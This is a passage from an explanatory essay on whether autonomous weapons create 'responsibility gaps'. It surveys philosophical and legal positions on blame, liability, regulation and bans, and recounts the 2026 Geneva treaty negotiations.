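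Taddeo and Blanchard permit the gambit only with non-lethal weapons, which are intended to disable equipment or to stop people without killing or permanently injuring them. They argue that with a lethal weapon, whoever takes the gambit is gambling with other people's lives. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but only on the assumption that somebody kills them intentionally rather than through a machine's unintended behaviour. The drone in the surrendering column example is lethal, so their proposal amounts to a ban in that case.

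The line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is less sharp than it looks, because it depends on what a weapon is for rather than what it does. A drone built to destroy radar dishes counts as non-lethal, though it may kill a technician next to one. Whoever launches it also risks killing someone, even if the risk is lower. The argument about enemy soldiers also seems too broad, because it would apply to artillery as well. Artillery often kills soldiers whom nobody targeted individually, and few people think this wrongs them in a special way.

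Chomanski raises a more practical objection, imagining an officer called Jay who takes the gambit and loses. If Jay is morally responsible for the damage, he should face some consequence, whether in court, in his career or to his reputation. Past practice makes this unlikely. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but punished nobody, although people had chosen the target. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on civilian deaths in Afghanistan, which described a military justice system that relied largely on soldiers' own accounts. A defendant's commanding officer could veto any prosecution, even if a trial might have raised questions about their own judgement as commander.

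Chomanski worries that if armies did hold people to their word, officers could instead become too cautious. He compares them to US drug regulators, who are blamed if a drug they approved kills patients, but not if patients die waiting for a good drug to be approved. In the early 1980s, Henry Miller's team was ready to approve the first insulin made by gene splicing after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor found the data compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

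A commander could reason in the same way. Suppose again that pilots wrongly kill surrendering soldiers in 20 of 10,000 attacks, and drones in 10. If she has accepted the blame for everything the drones do, she can expect to be blamed for 10 of those attacks if she sends drones. If she sends pilots, they take most of the blame for their 20 errors. Unless she would share the blame for at least half of those errors, she protects herself by sending the pilots, even though they wrongly kill surrendering soldiers twice as often.

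The army could remove this incentive by judging her decision instead of its outcome. It would then criticise her for sending pilots when drones were safer. But if sending a drone was the right decision, the army would have no reason to blame her when the drone made one of its rare errors, and the gambit would no longer close the responsibility gap.

Chomanski's worry about lenient armies has less to do with autonomy. Independent prosecutors would help as much after a pilot's crime as after a reckless drone deployment, so better organisation could correct this weakness. But his evidence suggests that armies have little incentive to correct it themselves.

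### What changes in the law can achieve

The legal scholar Neha Jain has examined how far existing doctrines could cover autonomous weapons. One is innocent agency, under which someone who uses another person as an unwitting instrument commits the crime himself. If a doctor secretly fills a syringe with poison and a nurse injects it, the law treats the doctor as the killer. A commander who deliberately sent a drone against surrendering troops might be guilty in the same way, even though the drone cannot be guilty of anything. But the commander would have to intend the crime, so the doctrine works only in easy cases.

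Lawmakers could go further and punish reckless or negligent use, or make somebody pay without proof of fault. Many legal systems already impose such strict liability for dangerous activities like blasting with explosives. The table shows what each approach would cover in the parked-lorries version of the bombing, where everybody took proper care.

| Legal basis | What a prosecutor or claimant must show | Covers the unforeseen behaviour? | Result |
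|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent agency | somebody used the drone to commit an intended crime | no | punishment |
| Offence of reckless or negligent use | somebody took an unjustified risk or too little care | no | punishment |
| Strict liability | the drone caused the harm | yes | compensation |
| State responsibility | the state breached an international obligation | possibly | reparation, and assurances that it will not happen again |

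State responsibility is the rule that a state answers under international law for what its armed forces do. A claimant generally does not have to prove that any particular officer was at fault. Even if nobody in the field controlled what the drone attacked, lawyers can still attribute the attack to the state through the people who decided to deploy the drone. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also examine whether a new weapon would break international law. A government that buys a targeting system without checking this may be in breach before anybody is hurt.

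The table's entry is "possibly" because lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake over a target breaks the law of war. If it does not, the state may owe nothing for the drone's unforeseen behaviour unless it should never have fielded the drone. The families also usually depend on their own government to bring a claim. Some people will also object that a claim against a state holds no individual responsible. The judges at Nuremberg wrote that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

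Liability without fault can still make weapons safer if the payments are large enough. Suppose an upgrade costs $2 million and would prevent five wrongful deaths. If the ministry has to pay $100,000 for each death, the upgrade saves it only $500,000, so it has no financial reason to buy it. At $500,000 for each death, the upgrade saves $2.5 million, which is more than it costs.

Families who receive such a payment may still want to see a guilty person punished, as people who have suffered a serious wrong tend to. As machines take over tasks in which people used to do harm, more harms will provoke this wish when nobody deserves the punishment. In 2016 the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher called this a retribution gap. A compensation fund cannot close it, because the families would still have no one to blame. Danaher warned that people might punish scapegoats instead, though he also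 saw an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to rely less on retribution.

Da Silva does not think the bare wish for retribution can justify holding anybody responsible. He cites research suggesting that people want somebody blamed for any large-scale harm, and thinks only a demand for punishment that survives reflection should count. It is doubtful that the demand survives in a hard case, because reflection shows that everybody involved has a good excuse. The wish is still a practical problem, because ministers who face grieving families and an angry press will be tempted to blame someone, and the officer who signed a blank cheque will be the easiest to blame.

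### Whether every gap needs closing

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but doubts that they are a serious problem. Champagne reports that Königs asks people who worry about them to explain why a machine's autonomy would remove anyone's responsibility, and why it would be bad if it did. A natural answer to the second question is that people will take less care if nobody is responsible for the results. Königs replies that anyone who acts negligently, recklessly or maliciously remains to blame, however autonomous the machine is. People therefore keep their incentive to be careful, and a gap can arise only when the harm is not due to anyone's carelessness or malice.

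Champagne answers that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. He thinks the term works like "calamity", which applies only to events that trouble someone, and not like "hurricane", which also applies to a storm far out at sea that troubles nobody. He argues that if Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem", Königs could not have accepted that it exists while denying that it is a problem.

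Königs anticipated this. If being a problem is part of the definition of a responsibility gap, he would say that there are no responsibility gaps. Champagne would count that as progress, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about the bombing, because someone who thinks the deaths were a tolerable accident can say either that the gap is not a problem or that there is no gap.

Champagne also has an argument that does not depend on the definition. Blame and punishment deter people from doing harm, so it is bad to be unable to assign responsibility. This is a reason to regret a gap, though a small one if Königs is right that careless people are still to blame. It also has to be weighed against other reasons, such as the number of wrongful attacks that the drones prevent.

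Champagne thinks only autonomy in a "strict free-will-like version" produces a responsibility gap. On his view, a robot is not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had some input into what it did. He illustrates this with the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, in which a revolver is loaded with cartoon cowboys who fly off in whatever direction they like. No existing weapon has that kind of autonomy. Even the drone that associated parked lorries with an ambush used software that engineers had designed, trained and tested. The usual examples of a gap in military AI may therefore not qualify, which makes Champagne's reply much less useful to critics of present weapons than it first appears.

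Da Silva thinks gaps may well exist but we should not always try to fill them. Filling a gap, in his sense, means that someone who is not fully responsible does some of what a fully responsible person would have owed, such as compensating the victims or apologising. The surrendering column is one of his opening examples. He proposes six conditions for filling a gap, and they give roughly the following results for the version with the parked lorries.

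| Condition for filling the gap | The bombing with the parked lorries |
|---|---|
| The harm is more than trivial | Many people died. |
| The gap was unavoidable, or there was a good reason to let it arise | The commander had good evidence that drones would wrongly kill fewer people than pilots. |
| Somebody can address the harm | The state can pay the families, explain the error and apologise. |
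| Doing so serves a purpose of responsibility | Compensation and explanations do. Making an example of an innocent officer does not. |
| One can fairly ask a particular person or body to do it | The state can pay and the commander can explain, but nobody deserves punishment. |
| Nothing else would serve the same purpose | A no-fault fund could pay the families without making any individual bear the cost. |

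The condition about avoiding gaps matters most for the distinction between circumstantial and conceptual gaps. In the hurried-supervisor version, the army could have avoided the gap. Da Silva regards filling such a gap as second best, though compensating the families may still be right once the harm has happened. A conceptual gap is a better candidate for filling, provided the army had a good enough reason to use the weapon at all.

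The need for a fair candidate counts against some ways of accepting blame in advance. In one of Da Silva's examples, several teams develop a medical AI system, and its licence requires them to name someone who will be responsible for its errors. A lottery decides which team makes the choice, and that team votes for its least popular member, who had only helped out. This satisfies the licence, but the wrong person now faces condemnation and legal liability. A blank cheque from a junior officer who feared for his promotion would be no fairer. Da Silva thinks it is unjust for one person to carry all the risk of something that benefits many people, even if that person had a real part in making it.

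Danaher has argued that letting a gap arise can even be desirable. If a hospital must choose which of two patients gets a treatment, for example, a machine could make the choice so that no doctor has to carry the guilt. This reasoning is much less attractive in war, because officers who dread being responsible for a wrongful killing have a reason to check the target again, which helps protect the people there.

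### Regulation or prohibition

If a gap is circumstantial, states have a reason to regulate how armies use the weapon. A rule could require a minimum time and a clear image for the supervisor, a second copy of the maintenance logs, or new tests whenever the software changes. If the problem is a missing screen, a government can require one and keep whatever the weapon does well, which it would lose by banning the weapon.

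A conceptual gap is a stronger ground for prohibition than a circumstantial one, because no standard of use would close it. But the argument for prohibition also needs something like Sparrow's premise that an army may not kill unless somebody is responsible for the death. Simpson and Müller accept that robots can leave nobody to blame and still think that armies may sometimes use them.

A ban can also be a reasonable response to a circumstantial gap if armies could close the gap but will not. Chomanski's evidence about military justice supports the worry that they will not. However, a ban may be no easier to enforce than a rule about supervision. The same drone can often work with or without an operator depending on its software, so someone inspecting the aircraft may not be able to tell whether it can choose its own targets.

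The legal scholar Carrie McDougall doubts that accountability should decide the matter. She thinks the first question is whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is unlawful even if a general has promised to answer for every death. That order is sensible, but it leaves the question of accountability open, because the families would have nobody to blame even if the drone with the parked lorries complied with the law more often than pilots do.

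Many proposals combine regulation and prohibition. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Stop Killer Robots coalition would also ban weapons that target people and weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

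Such rules would ban the drone from the surrendering column example, since it targets people, but might allow a mine like Captor, which attacked submarines, with restrictions. They would ban the drone in every version of the bombing, including the one in which a better screen would have closed the gap. An argument from responsibility alone does not justify a ban that broad. Supporters of the ban also cite other grounds, such as the danger to civilians and how easily armed groups and criminals might obtain the weapons.

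### The negotiations in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the convention's expert group agreed on guiding principles, one of which requires humans to remain responsible because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". That year the Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, recommended that people "remain responsible" for the outcomes of military AI.

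A principle that people must remain responsible is a rule for states to follow, and it does not show that somebody will be at fault after every strike. Governments that see no need for a treaty can still cite such a principle to deny that there is a gap. If all gaps are circumstantial, an army can follow the rule by improving its practice. But if some are conceptual, it can do so only by giving up certain weapons or by holding people liable when they did nothing wrong.

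Campaigners claim that responsibility is already weakening. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and an "erosion of accountability" for violations of international law. The phrase covers both kinds of gap. That suits a campaign, because either gap would be a reason to act, but it is less helpful to a diplomat who has to decide whether a particular weapon needs a rule or a ban.

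The expert group's final report of September 2026 sets out elements for a possible instrument but leaves open whether it would be binding. In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted at the United Nations for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

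The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

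The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said that the talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate. On that question, the two kinds of gap could lead to different rules. Delegations that disagree about conceptual gaps could still agree that a supervisor needs more than four seconds and more information than a blank screen provides, because that rule doesn't depend on whether autonomy itself removes responsibility. Agreeing on rules for a drone that hunts soldiers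 behind enemy jamming would be much harder. Even if all the delegations accepted that nobody might be to blame for the drone's errors, they would still have to decide whether that is a reason to prohibit a weapon that may wrongly kill fewer people than the pilots it replaces.
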